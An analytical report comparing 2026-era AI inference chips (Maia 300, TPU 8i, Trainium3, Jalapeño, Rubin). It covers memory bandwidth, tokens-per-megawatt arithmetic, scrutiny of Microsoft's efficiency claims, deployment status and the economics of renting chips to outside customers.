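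Models may also change faster than chips. OpenAI had its concept in late 2024, and most Jalapeños will arrive about three years later. Since then, reasoning models and agents have changed the mix of prompt, cached and generated tokens. OpenAI limits the risk by keeping the chip general, with small matrix blocks and one pool for all phases. TechInsights also points out that business customers build products around a particular model and keep using it, so a chip that suits existing models will still be useful.

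OpenAI also intends to replace the chip soon. In August it said that a second generation was "deep in development" and a third was taking shape. The second should improve performance per watt, and the third should make very fast answers economical. According to TrendForce, Bloomberg reported that the second could reach tape-out within months.

### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's designs

Microsoft could use some of this work in its own chips. In January 2025, it said that its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property covered both models and infrastructure (Microsoft, 2025). Under a new agreement that October, its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end by 2030 at the latest (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft kept its rights to intellectual property "related to data center hardware and software", which the agreement does not count as research methods, and lost only its rights to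 OpenAI's consumer hardware.

Nadella's remarks two weeks later match those terms. When the podcast's hosts asked how much access Microsoft had to OpenAI's chip programme, he answered, "All of it," with consumer hardware as the only exception. He said Microsoft would first build OpenAI's designs for OpenAI and then extend them. investingLive (2025) reported that Microsoft's access to the chip research runs through 2030, but in the published terms that date applies to the research methods, and the hardware rights have no stated end date.

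The companies amended the agreement in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says its licence to OpenAI's "models and products" still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention rights to chip designs, though it lists next-generation silicon among the companies' joint projects. An amendment usually leaves in place whatever it does not change, so Microsoft probably still has those rights.

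It is less clear how much Microsoft has used OpenAI's designs. The Decoder reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the Jalapeño chips, which fits Nadella's plan to build the designs for OpenAI first. Maia 300 shows little sign of the second step, using those designs in Microsoft's own chips. It has four compute chiplets, while Jalapeño has one die, and it keeps Maia 200's software-controlled memory, while Jalapeño uses caches.

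## What the performance and efficiency claims show

All four companies publish peak specifications for their chips, which are fairly easy to compare. Their claims about speed or efficiency in use are hard to compare because the companies measure themselves against different rivals, use different models and count power in different ways.

### The chips side by side

The table includes Rubin, the Nvidia GPU that the custom chips will have to compete with. Rubin's memory capacity comes from Deutscher, and its other figures are those Nvidia announced in January 2026.

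| | Maia 300 | TPU 8i | Trainium3 | Jalapeño | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 288 GB | 288 GB | 144 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 18 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 15.4 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | About 13.8 petaFLOPS (inferred) | 10.1 petaFLOPS | 2.5 petaFLOPS | 13.4 petaFLOPS | 50 petaFLOPS |
| Chips in a scale-up group | 96 (one rack) | 1,024 active | 144 | 128 | 72 |
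| Bandwidth of the group | 1,730 TB/s | 8,800 TB/s | 706 TB/s | 1,970 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s |
| Rated power per chip | 950 W | No firm figure | No firm figure | 700 W | No firm figure |
| In service | 2027 (planned) | "Coming soon" in November 2026 | December 2025 | End of 2026 (planned) | 2026 |

The 950 W figure for Maia 300 comes from Frontier's *Microsoft Maia 300 Shifts AI Competition to Integrated Inference* (2026). Schilling's 1 kW figure was probably rounded.

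The chips can be ranked most reliably by memory bandwidth, because every company states it as the peak rate at which the chip reads its HBM. With 64 users, each decode step of the hypothetical model from the first section would take at least 5.2 milliseconds on one Rubin and at least 6.3 on one Maia 300.

Even this ranking depends on whether the comparison is between single chips or the systems built from them. A TPU 8i has less than half the bandwidth of a Maia 300, but a TPU 8i pod has about five times the bandwidth of a Maia 300 rack because it contains over ten times as many chips. The pod also fills many racks and must draw far more power. A fair comparison would hold power or cost constant, but the table has too few figures for either.

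The comparison in the arithmetic row is the weakest. Maia 300's figure is based on the assumption that the "up to 36%" gain over Maia 200 applies to each accelerator. Nvidia quotes 50 petaFLOPS for Rubin in inference but 35 in training, both in its own 4-bit format, so the peak depends on the kind of calculation. The formats also differ, with one scaling factor for every 16 numbers in Nvidia's and one for every 32 in MXFP4.

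Ranking chips by operations per second alone would also put too much weight on arithmetic capacity, which decode seldom uses fully. An index from the research group Epoch AI addresses this by comparing chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as operations per second (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

### What tokens per megawatt measures

Microsoft's main claim for Maia 300 is 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". The measure is a simple ratio:

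$$\text{tokens per megawatt} = \frac{\text{tokens produced per second}}{\text{power drawn, in megawatts}}$$

Tokens per second per megawatt is the number of tokens a system produces from a million joules of energy, because a megawatt is a million joules per second. A system that produces a million tokens per second per megawatt uses one joule per token. One that produces 40% more uses 29% less energy per token.

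The result depends heavily on the conditions. The next table applies the decode formula to a single Maia 300 running the invented model. The starting case has 64 users, 50 GB of weights in FP8 and 1 GB of KV cache per user. It uses a power figure of 1.74 kW, the accelerator's share of the rack's 167 kW. Each later row changes one condition.

| Change from the starting case | Tokens/s, each user | Tokens/s, all users | Tokens/s per megawatt |
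|---|---|---|---|
| None | 158 | 10,100 | 5.8 million |
| Weights in 4 bits | 202 | 12,900 | 7.4 million |
| Model twice as large | 110 | 7,000 | 4.0 million |
| 3 GB of cache per user | 74 | 4,800 | 2.7 million |
| 16 users | 273 | 4,400 | 2.5 million |
| Power of the chip alone | 158 | 10,100 | 10.6 million |
| Power of the site, 20% above the racks | 158 | 10,100 | 4.8 million |

These are best cases, and a real rack would draw somewhat less than its maximum power. Yet the results range from 2.5 million to 10.6 million, even though the hardware is the same in every row. Counting only the chip's power raises the figure by 83%, about twice the lead that Microsoft claims over GPUs. A comparison therefore means little unless both systems run the same model in the same number format, with the same context length and speed per user, and the tester measures power at the same point in both.

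The choice of which tokens to count matters as much, and so does the choice between rated and actual power. For a request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, counting every token gives a figure nine times as high as counting only the answer. OpenAI divided Jalapeño's output by its 700 W rating, although the chip drew 550 W or less, so the result was at least a fifth lower than actual power would have given.

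InfoQ reports that practitioners questioned Microsoft's efficiency claim after the announcement. According to Frontier, TechTarget objected that Microsoft has not disclosed the models, latency targets and measurement assumptions in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the comparison. Microsoft also hasn't named the GPU used in the comparison. Deutscher thinks it is likely to be Nvidia's, but that leaves the generation unknown.

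Microsoft's engineers know that one number cannot describe an inference system. In January, Dighe and Levin wrote that an "efficient frontier" increasingly defines inference. This frontier is a curve that could show, for one machine, how total output falls as each user gets faster answers. The gap between two machines' curves can vary greatly along their length. On one model, Jalapeño's lead over Nvidia's GB300 was 1.7 times at peak throughput and 104 times at the fastest speed the GB300 could reach. Microsoft has published one point for Maia 300, without saying where on the curve it lies.

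The 40% gain is also a forecast. Peddie writes that Microsoft "expects" it, and production deployments do not begin until 2027. Forecasts for hardware this close to production can be accurate, since engineers can run prototypes and simulate whole racks, but nobody has yet measured a full superpod serving customers.

### Seven times the output from twice the chips

Microsoft says a full Maia 300 rack should produce up to seven times as many tokens as a rack of its previous chip, Maia 200, and that performance per watt should be more than 2.5 times as high.

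The two claims are consistent. If output rises sevenfold and efficiency rises by at least 2.5 times, the new rack can draw at most 2.8 times as much power as the old one. That would put a Maia 200 rack at 60 kW or more. Its 48 accelerators have a combined rating of 36 kW, which leaves at least 24 kW, or 40% of the total, for hosts, switches and cooling. The share in a Maia 300 rack is similar, at about 45%.

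The sevenfold gain is harder to explain. A Maia 300 rack has twice as many accelerators, so Peddie calculates that each one must produce 3.5 times as many tokens. Memory bandwidth rises only 2.6 times per accelerator, or 5.1 times per rack, which leaves a factor of 1.36 unexplained.

This happens to match the 36% rise in computing power, but multiplying the two gains would overstate the speedup. A calculation runs faster only if the chip improves whichever it is waiting for, arithmetic or memory. On the more generous reading of the 36%, a rack's arithmetic speed rises by a factor of 2.7, so a workload that waits for both at different times would run between 2.7 and 5.1 times faster, not the seven times that multiplying suggests.

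The speed that each user gets could make up the difference. Suppose every user must receive *s* tokens a second. The rack then has to read all the weights *s* times a second, whatever the number of users, and only the remaining bandwidth can go to KV caches. Rearranging the decode formula gives the total output:

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{B - sW}{K}$$

As before, *B* is the bandwidth, *W* the size of the weights and *K* the size of each user's cache. Reading the weights takes a fixed amount of bandwidth. A rack with little bandwidth uses a large share of it for this, so extra bandwidth increases its output more than proportionally.

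The table shows this for a model with a trillion 4-bit weights (500 GB in total), with one copy per rack and 1 GB of cache per user.

| Speed for each user | Maia 200 rack | Maia 300 rack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 311,000 tokens/s | 1.70 million tokens/s | 5.5 times |
| 100 tokens/s | 286,000 tokens/s | 1.68 million tokens/s | 5.9 times |
| 200 tokens/s | 236,000 tokens/s | 1.63 million tokens/s | 6.9 times |
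| 400 tokens/s | 136,000 tokens/s | 1.53 million tokens/s | 11 times |

At about 200 tokens a second per user, bandwidth alone would explain the sevenfold gain, so the claim is plausible for services that need quick answers, such as coding agents. The Maia 200 design team typically targets a slower 20 to 30 milliseconds per token, or 33 to 50 tokens a second. At those speeds the gain from bandwidth is about 5.5 times or slightly less, and something else would have to supply a further factor of about 1.3.

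Several features of the new chip could do that:

- **Narrower storage.** Keeping the caches in 6 bits instead of 8 would cut the data read for them by a quarter, which is worth a factor of 1.33.
- **Better use of the memory.** In the design team's tests, memory-limited multiplications on Maia 200 reached at most 56% of the rated bandwidth. Reaching 73% on Maia 300 would be enough.
- **The network.** The calculation assumes that a whole rack can share one copy of the model without delay. Maia 200 connects only four chips directly, so it probably falls further short of this ideal than Maia 300 does.
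- **Softmax.** The new vector instructions shorten a step that grows with the length of the conversation.

Better use of memory would help every customer with every model, but storing numbers in narrower formats may make answers worse. Maia 200 could also get part of the same gain from narrower formats by running the same compressed model. Microsoft's Borkar and Dighe, quoted by Deutscher, say these formats allow "more concurrent sessions within the same power envelope". Microsoft has not said whether both racks in the comparison used the same format.

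"Up to" normally means the best of several results, and the last row of the table shows how easily the best case can differ from the typical one. The sevenfold figure is credible as a favourable case, but the fivefold rise in bandwidth is a safer guide for planning a data centre.

### Two claims against GPUs that do not multiply

Microsoft has also compared Maia 200 with GPUs. Chiappetta (2026), in *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster*, reports the claim as 1.7 times the token throughput per watt of leading GPUs, for core AI features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork. If Maia 300 is at least 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200, it should be far ahead of those GPUs:

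$$1.7 \times 2.5 = 4.25$$

Yet Microsoft claims only 1.4 times the tokens per megawatt of leading GPU systems. The two figures differ by a factor of three.

If Maia 300 produces 1.4 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GPU systems, and at least 2.5 times as many as Maia 200, then Maia 200 produces at most 56% as many as the GPU systems. That puts Maia 200 at least 44% behind, whereas the earlier comparison put it 70% ahead of leading GPUs. Either the Maia 300 comparison used much better GPUs, or the two comparisons measured different work, or both.

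A newer GPU is the obvious explanation. Rubin entered service between the two Maia launches, and it has much more bandwidth than Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, so it would be much harder to beat. A 40% lead over Rubin would be a strong result. If output were proportional to memory bandwidth, that lead would imply that a rack of 72 Rubins draws about 214 kW, or about 3 kW for each GPU and its share of the rack. Anyone who can measure a Rubin rack's power draw could check that figure.

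But the baseline could equally be Blackwell. Jalapeño has about 16% more memory bandwidth per rated watt than Maia 300, and in OpenAI's tests its peak throughput per kilowatt was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of Blackwell systems. With its lower bandwidth per watt, Maia 300 might be expected to achieve 1.3 to 1.6 times Blackwell's figure, and Microsoft's 1.4 falls within that range. If the baseline is Blackwell, the GPU used for comparison may have changed little between the two claims, and the workload would have to account for most of the factor of three.

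The 1.7 and 40% figures may also come from different workloads. The 1.7 figure is for features that Microsoft runs itself, which it can tune for the chip and serve at whatever speed suits the chip best. Chiappetta mentions no workload for the 40% figure. Microsoft aims Maia 300 at long contexts and agents, and a test built around those would differ from one built around short tasks in Teams. Microsoft may also have counted power differently, using the chip's power for one figure and the rack's or site's for the other. The earlier table showed that this alone can change a result by more than 80%.

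The 4.25 figure is therefore meaningless as a measure of Maia 300's advantage over any GPU. The 40% figure is the only direct claim, and its significance depends almost entirely on which GPU Microsoft used for comparison. If that was Blackwell, Maia 300 would be roughly level with other new custom chips, but perhaps behind Rubin, which Microsoft could buy instead.

Microsoft's cost claim uses yet another baseline. When it launched the earlier Maia 200, Microsoft claimed 30% better performance per dollar than "the latest generation hardware in our fleet today", or about 23% less money for the same work. That hardware is whatever Microsoft had installed by January 2026, at prices only Microsoft knows, so the figure can't be combined with either of the power claims.

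### The January chart

The same announcement included a chart of peak specifications for Maia 200, Trainium3 and Google's Ironwood. Microsoft used the chart to argue that it had the fastest in-house chip of any hyperscaler. According to the chart, Maia 200 was three times as fast as Trainium3 in FP4 and faster than Ironwood in FP8.

NAND Research puts Maia 200's peak FP4 performance at 10.15 petaFLOPS. According to StorageReview's *Maia 200 Signals Microsoft's Push Toward Custom Silicon for AI Inference*, that is twice the chip's FP8 rate and eight times its BF16 rate.

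| | Maia 200 | Trainium3 | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 10.2 petaFLOPS | 2.5 petaFLOPS | No separate figure |
| FP8 | 5.1 petaFLOPS | 2.5 petaFLOPS | 4.6 petaFLOPS |
| BF16 | 1.3 petaFLOPS | 0.67 petaFLOPS | 2.3 petaFLOPS |
| HBM bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 7.3 TB/s |
| Minimum decode step, 64 users | 16.3 ms | 23.3 ms | 15.6 ms |

Maia 200 is actually four times as fast as Trainium3 in FP4, so Microsoft either understated the advantage or meant "three times more". Both figures are for 4-bit arithmetic, but the comparison overstates Maia 200's practical advantage because Trainium3 does FP4 arithmetic no faster than FP8. Trainium customers can therefore calculate in FP8 at the same speed and keep the extra accuracy. When both chips use FP8, Maia 200 is only twice as fast.

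Some Maia 200 users may not get the full FP4 rate either. According to StorageReview, the chip can multiply 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. Developers use this mix when rounding the activations to 4 bits would make the model's answers worse, but it may run below the FP4 peak.

Microsoft's claim holds against Ironwood in FP8, the format Microsoft chose, where Maia 200's peak is about 10% higher. In BF16, Ironwood is about 1.8 times as fast, which matters little for a service that runs in FP8 but does matter for training, which Ironwood is also used for. Ironwood also has slightly more memory bandwidth, so by the decode formula it would generate the answer slightly faster than Maia 200. For inference, the chart suggests that Maia 200 was well ahead of Trainium3 per chip and about level with Ironwood.

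### What outsiders have measured

MLPerf is the best-known set of public tests for AI hardware. Companies run the tests on their own machines and submit the results, which other participants can inspect. The rules fix the model and the accuracy it must reach, and the test that imitates a live service also limits how long users may wait. These rules specify several conditions that Microsoft left open. MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, has a suite for inference in data centres and a working group on power. Companies can choose whether to report power, so a fast result does not always come with an efficiency figure.

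According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), the October 2026 round added a test of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and then answers from them. The test's prompts are long, so it should resemble the work Microsoft intends for Maia 300 more closely than tests with short questions do. The round's new agent test is for edge hardware, meaning machines outside large data centres, so its results are of little use for judging rack-sized systems.

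InferenceX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark that OpenAI used for Jalapeño, is better suited to checking a claim like Microsoft's because it tests a system at many speeds per user. The results show the curve that Dighe and Levin describe instead of a single point on it.

The public evidence for the chips is very uneven:

| Chip | Main evidence on speed or efficiency | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 300 | Forecasts relative to Maia 200 and unnamed GPUs | Microsoft |
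| Maia 200 | Timings of 6,143 matrix multiplications and one small model | Microsoft's design team |
| TPU 8i | Up to 80% more inference per dollar than Ironwood | Google |
| Trainium3 | Speed of its copy engines | SemiAnalysis, with help from Amazon |
| Trainium3 | 400 tokens a second with the Ergo model | AWS |
| Jalapeño | Three open models on InferenceX | OpenAI, with SemiAnalysis verifying the runs |
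| Rubin | Inference results published in July 2026 | Nvidia and CoreWeave |

Jalapeño's claims have the strongest evidence of the four custom chips. OpenAI named the rivals, models and prompt lengths in its tests, and outsiders watched the runs. But the efficiency figures cover only the chip packages and omit the rest of the system, including Jalapeño's second rack of host computers. Efficiency for the complete system could be noticeably lower, although Nvidia's systems also need hosts and switches.

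Microsoft offers developers a preview of the Maia 200 software kit, which includes a simulator and a cost calculator, according to *maia 200*. Outsiders can use these tools to estimate how a model would run, but Microsoft wrote the simulator, so its results are not an independent check on Microsoft's figures.

Frontier advises companies to rely on tests that use their own prompts, context lengths, numbers of users and latency targets. This is sensible for buyers because such tests measure the service they will get, but the tests can't show which chip is better. Microsoft runs some of the same models on both Maia and Nvidia hardware, and as Peddie points out, a change of hardware doesn't necessarily change the model a customer sees. A customer who times Copilot's answers is measuring the combined effect of the model, the software, the load that day and an unknown mixture of chips.

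## Where the chips run and who may use them

Late in 2026, most customers could not use the newest inference chip from any of the four companies, although all four had announced one. Announcements often blur how far along a chip is, so it helps to separate four stages:

1. The company has announced the chip and published some specifications.
2. The manufacturer makes the chip in volume, and the company installs it in data centres.
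3. The chip answers requests from real users.
4. Outside customers can run their own models on it.

"In production" can mean the second stage, when a factory makes chips in volume, or the third, when a system handles real requests. Deutscher means the third stage when she writes that Microsoft already uses Maia 200 in production.

The fourth stage is also easy to misread, because there are three kinds of access to a chip. Someone who asks Microsoft's Copilot a question can't choose the model or the chip it runs on. A developer who calls a model through Foundry, Microsoft's service for businesses that build on AI models, can choose the model but not the chip. Only a customer who rents the chip itself can load any model onto it and write kernels for it. The last column of the table counts only this third kind of access.

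| Chip | Announced | Installed in volume | Serving users | Open to outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 | January 2026 | Yes, number undisclosed | Yes, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | No, only a preview of the software kit |
| Maia 300 | October 2026 | Planned for 2027 | No | No plan announced |
| Ironwood | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TPU 8i | April 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | "Coming soon" in November 2026 |
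| Trainium3 | By December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trainium3SR | December 2026 | Undisclosed | In a limited preview | In a limited preview |
| Jalapeño | June 2026 | Planned to start by the end of 2026 | No sign of it yet | No, and OpenAI has no plans to sell it |

Google and Amazon each have a chip that has passed all four stages. Microsoft has one that has passed three. The first stage is the only one that OpenAI's chip has clearly passed.

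### Maia 100 and Maia 200

Microsoft announced Maia 100 in November 2023 to power Copilot and the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator, claiming better performance per dollar*. How much of that work the chip did is unclear. Kitson (2026), in *Microsoft Maia 300 chip to reduce dependence on Nvidia*, writes that "earlier versions" of Maia, which could include Maia 100, already run Microsoft's own AI and OpenAI's models. But when Microsoft described its chips at work in October 2026, its examples came from Maia 200. Maia 100's use was probably limited, because Microsoft would have had good reason to mention the chip if it had run a large service for three years.

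The evidence for Maia 200 is much better. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200, its 'powerhouse' accelerator* reports that when Microsoft announced the chip in January 2026, the company was already installing it in its US Central region and planned to install it next in US West 3, near Phoenix. (A region is a group of data centres that a cloud company runs as one location.) By October the chip was also in Europe and Australia, according to The Straits Times. It runs OpenAI's models, Microsoft's own MAI models and leading open-source models.

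The Maia 200 has spread widely, reaching three continents in nine months, but Microsoft has not published how many it has installed. A few racks in each place would be enough to support the statement.

Microsoft seems to have installed the chip quickly. In its launch post, the company said that AI models ran on the chip within days of the first packaged parts arriving, and that the time from first silicon to the first rack in a data centre was less than half that of "comparable AI infrastructure programs", which it did not name.

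Microsoft has taken longer to move products onto Maia 200 than early reports suggested. In January, TechRadar reported that Foundry was already using the chip. In October, Scott Guthrie, Microsoft's head of cloud and AI, said that the chip was serving Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Foundry and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, would follow by the end of the year, according to Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026).

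Chowdhry (2026), in *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200, A New Inference Accelerator*, described the same January announcement as a plan, writing that Microsoft "will" deploy Maia 200 to serve several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and to improve the economics of Foundry and Microsoft 365 Copilot. This fits Guthrie's October statement better. TechRadar may have reported the plan as something already done, or Foundry may have run some early work on the chip that Microsoft did not count as a full move.

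Microsoft held Ignite, its annual conference for business customers, in San Francisco from 17 to 20 November. It would have been a natural occasion to announce that the two products had moved. InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists highlights including a database, a standalone gateway for AI services and new features in Foundry, but nothing about Maia. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) summarises that service's news as updates for agents, developer tools, models, training and governance. There was no sign at the conference that Microsoft had met its target, though it still had a month of the year left to do so.

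Microsoft is willing to rent out chips of its own design, as shown by InfoQ's listing of virtual machines that run on Cobalt 200, the company's general-purpose processor. Most ordinary server software already runs on processors of this type, so customers can move to Cobalt with little work. Maia is much harder to offer to outside customers because it needs a compiler and kernels written for it.

Microsoft is also deploying new chips more slowly than its announcement dates suggest. It announced Maia 200 about 26 months after Maia 100, and Maia 300 only nine months after that. But it was already installing Maia 200 when it announced that chip, and it will not start production deployments of Maia 300 until 2027, so the two installations are at least a year apart.

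### A million chips and 1.7 gigawatts

Microsoft plans to deploy "potentially more than a million" Maia 300s in 2027 for its internal AI services, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle. Kitson gives the figure without "potentially", but Microsoft has not committed to that number.

At the rack's 167 kW for 96 accelerators, or about 1.74 kW each, a million Maia 300s would draw:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{96} \times 167 \text{ kW} \approx 1.74 \text{ GW}$$

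That is about 10,400 racks, or 81 full superpods. If cooling and other building equipment add 20%, the sites would need about 2.1 GW.

AFP, in The Straits Times, reports that Microsoft plans to deploy enough Maia chips to draw "several gigawatts". A million Maia 300s would use a large part of that power, but probably not all of it. Allowing the same 20% for the buildings, 3 GW would power about 1.4 million. The two figures are compatible, because the gigawatt plan covers the whole Maia family and starts in 2027 with no stated end, while the million-chip figure covers one model in one year.

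According to Kitson, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs draws 142 kW, or about 1.97 kW per GPU. The power for a million Maia 300s could therefore run about 880,000 of those GPUs. This comparison doesn't account for how many tokens each fleet would produce.

Installing a million chips in one year would be demanding. Microsoft would have to set up an average of 200 racks a week if it started in January, or 400 a week if it started in July. Each chip needs eight stacks of HBM4, so suppliers would have to deliver eight million stacks. A shortage of memory, TSMC's newest chips or finished buildings could delay the programme.

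Microsoft has some flexibility in where it installs the racks, because they can also go into older, air-cooled data centres. It can also afford a large programme. Kitson puts the company's expected capital spending for calendar 2026 at more than €157 billion. The first deployments in 2027 will quite likely happen on time, since the chip's design is finished enough for Microsoft to publish detailed specifications, but the full million is much less certain.

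### How much work Microsoft has for them

*Microsoft makes ‘biggest bet yet’ on its own silicon* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Maia chips will handle most of the AI work behind Copilot and Microsoft's other products. Microsoft has not given a date for this. Peddie notes that it has named no outside customers either, so demand for the chips has to come from products Microsoft runs itself.

The best-known of these is Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft has about 450 million commercial seats (paid user accounts at businesses and other organisations), and fewer than 7% of them have a paid Copilot subscription, according to *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote* (Yeung, 2026). That is fewer than 32 million users, so a million Maia 300s would be about one chip for every 30 users.

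Chat alone could not keep a million chips busy, because each chip can serve many people at once. By the earlier estimate, a full Maia 300 rack has enough memory for a model with a trillion weights and about 27,000 KV caches of 1 GB, one per conversation. All 10,400 racks could hold about 280 million conversations at once, or nine for every paying Copilot user. Even if two-thirds of the chips did only prefill, there would be room for about three conversations per user, and most users are not waiting for an answer at any given moment.

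But if an agent working through a long task needs 10 GB of cache, as much as ten of those conversations, the same racks could hold only about 28 million agents. That is fewer than one per paying user, and a user might run several at once. Yeung describes Autopilot, a part of Copilot that works by itself over long periods. If many office workers start to use such tools, a million chips would no longer seem excessive.

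Microsoft is promoting what it calls Hybrid Intelligence, in which a Windows computer handles simpler tasks itself and sends only the harder ones to the cloud. Yeung explains that this is meant to save customers money on tokens. It could also reduce demand for Maia by leaving fewer tasks for the cloud.

The plan therefore makes sense only if Microsoft expects far more use of Copilot or a lot of other work to move to Maia. GitHub Copilot and Foundry are the obvious candidates. Foundry is especially important because its customers are outside companies, whose demand does not depend on how many office workers pay for Copilot. If Foundry's move to Maia slips into 2027, Microsoft will find it harder to judge how many Maia 300s it needs.

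### Google and Amazon: chips for rent

Google uses TPUs to train its Gemini models and also rents them to other companies. Its largest known outside commitment is to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Peake reports that Google will supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs. Anthropic announced this as an expansion of its use of Google Cloud, which suggests that it will rent the chips rather than own them.

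"Up to a million" TPUs is a maximum, and Anthropic may be using fewer now. Many of the million are likely to be Ironwoods, because Ironwood was the newest TPU that Google Cloud's customers could rent in November 2026. A million Ironwoods would fill about 109 of Google's largest Ironwood pods.

The figure for Amazon is firmer because it describes chips already in use. Peake, citing a TechCrunch article from March 2026, writes that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips. Trainium3 had been generally available for only about three months by then, so most of the million were probably Trainium2s. No other custom-chip deployment described here is known to be both this large and already running an outside customer's models.

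The TechCrunch article's headline also lists OpenAI and Apple among the companies that Trainium has "won over". This shows that OpenAI has turned to Amazon's chip while developing its own, but not how many Trainiums it uses, or whether it uses them to train models or to answer users' questions, both of which the chip is built to do.

Microsoft should have begun installing Maia 300 by the time the first Trainium4 systems arrive in the second half of 2027. But Microsoft has not offered to rent out the chip, so a customer who wants to rent a custom chip with as much memory may have to wait for Trainium4 or Google's TPU 8i.

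Unusually, Anthropic runs Claude on the chips of two competing clouds. It has to maintain software for both, but it can shift work to whichever has capacity.

### Where Jalapeño will go

OpenAI has working Jalapeño chips, but there was no public sign by early December that they were serving users. The tests that Shan and colleagues checked in OpenAI's labs show that the hardware works, but in a lab the company can choose the models and the load, and failures don't affect users. Free Press Journal's *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI still planned to deploy the chip in its computing infrastructure by the end of the year.

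OpenAI said in June that it would deploy its Jalapeño chips at gigawatt scale with data-centre partners, over several generations. ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) names Microsoft as one of those partners, which is consistent with The Decoder's report that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips. Microsoft could install two families of custom chips, Maia for its own products and Jalapeño for OpenAI.

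A second possible site belongs to SB Energy, an energy company majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that OpenAI may put about 300 MW of Jalapeños in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy. A system of 128 accelerators draws about 160 kW, or 1.25 kW per accelerator, so 300 MW would power about 240,000 of them. If the 300 MW must also cover cooling and other building equipment, the number falls to about 200,000.

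That is a big installation for a first chip, but it is only 3% of the 10 GW that OpenAI and Broadcom agreed to deploy by the end of 2029. To reach 10 GW in the three years after the first deployment, they would have to add an average of eleven sites of that size a year. The early years are bound to be slower, since OpenAI plans most of the 2027 increase in production for late in the year, so the later years would have to be faster.

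Until then OpenAI depends on other companies' chips. Besides Nvidia's GPUs, it uses Cerebras chips to answer users' requests, and it has committed to 6 GW of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, according to Peake. The AMD commitment is 20 times the capacity of the proposed SB Energy site. Like the agreement with Broadcom, it covers future purchases rather than chips already installed.

Microsoft's Maia 200 already runs OpenAI's models for Copilot, so the models reached users on Microsoft's custom chip before they did on OpenAI's own, Jalapeño.

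### Why a count of chips is misleading

"A million chips" appears in the plans or contracts of three of the four companies. The three quantities are far apart, both in how certain they are and in what they could do. Memory bandwidth gives a rough idea of how much decode work each fleet could handle:

| Fleet | Status | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million Trainium2s | Running Claude by March 2026, if most were this generation | 2.9 million TB/s |
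| 1 million Ironwoods | Ceiling of Anthropic's agreement with Google, if all are this generation | 7.3 million TB/s |
| 1 million Maia 300s | Possible deployment in 2027 | 18 million TB/s |
| 240,000 Jalapeños | One site under discussion | 3.7 million TB/s |

A million Maia 300s would have about six times the bandwidth of a million Trainium2s. OpenAI's possible site at SB Energy would have more bandwidth than the Trainium fleet with about a quarter as many chips. A chip count is therefore hard to interpret without the chips' generation. These bandwidth totals leave out the network, the software and the arithmetic needed for prefill and training, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

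The order is almost reversed when the fleets are ranked by how certain they are. Amazon's Trainium chips were already in use in March, while the two fleets with the newest memory were still only planned in early December. The order could change considerably by the end of 2027 if Microsoft comes close to its million chips and OpenAI's production rises as planned.

### What outside customers bring

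Google and Amazon rent out their chips, but Microsoft and OpenAI do not. This choice affects the chip as well as the business.

The simplest benefit of outside customers is volume, because a company spends about the same on designing a chip whether it makes a hundred thousand or a million. Anthropic's agreements give Google and Amazon a reason to order far more chips than they might need for their own products.

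Outside customers can also even out demand. Suppose an office assistant uses all its chips for ten hours a day and a fifth of them for the other fourteen. On average, only 53% of the chips are in use. If the company could rent the idle ones at night to customers with large batches of documents to process, it could use nearly all of them around the clock. A company that runs only its own products on its chips has fewer ways to use them when demand is low, although having users in many time zones helps even out demand for a global product like Copilot.

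A chip used internally saves its owner money on other hardware, but only while the owner has work for it. Renting chips out can also bring in income when the owner's own products grow more slowly than planned. Microsoft could get much of this benefit through Foundry without renting out the chips, because Foundry's customers pay to use the models that would run on them.

The effect on software is harder to measure but may matter more in the long run. Outsiders write programs that a chip's designers might not think to try, and when those programs fail, they reveal bugs. SemiAnalysis's engineers found several in Amazon's new PyTorch software within a couple of weeks. A customer like Anthropic can help more, because its engineers write kernels for the hardware and can tell Amazon exactly what slows them down.

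Microsoft gets less of this help. Outsiders can try programs in the Maia software kit's simulator and report problems, but a simulator can't expose every fault that appears when thousands of real chips run together. Microsoft has to rely on its own services to find the rest.

### What outside customers cost

Customers who rent a chip expect documentation, support from engineers, and programs that still work next year. Internal teams can manage with less. Google, for example, changes its machine code with each TPU generation, so everyone has to recompile. This is a minor nuisance for Google's own developers, who can easily get help from the compiler team, but it gives outside customers a reason to demand good tools and plenty of warning.

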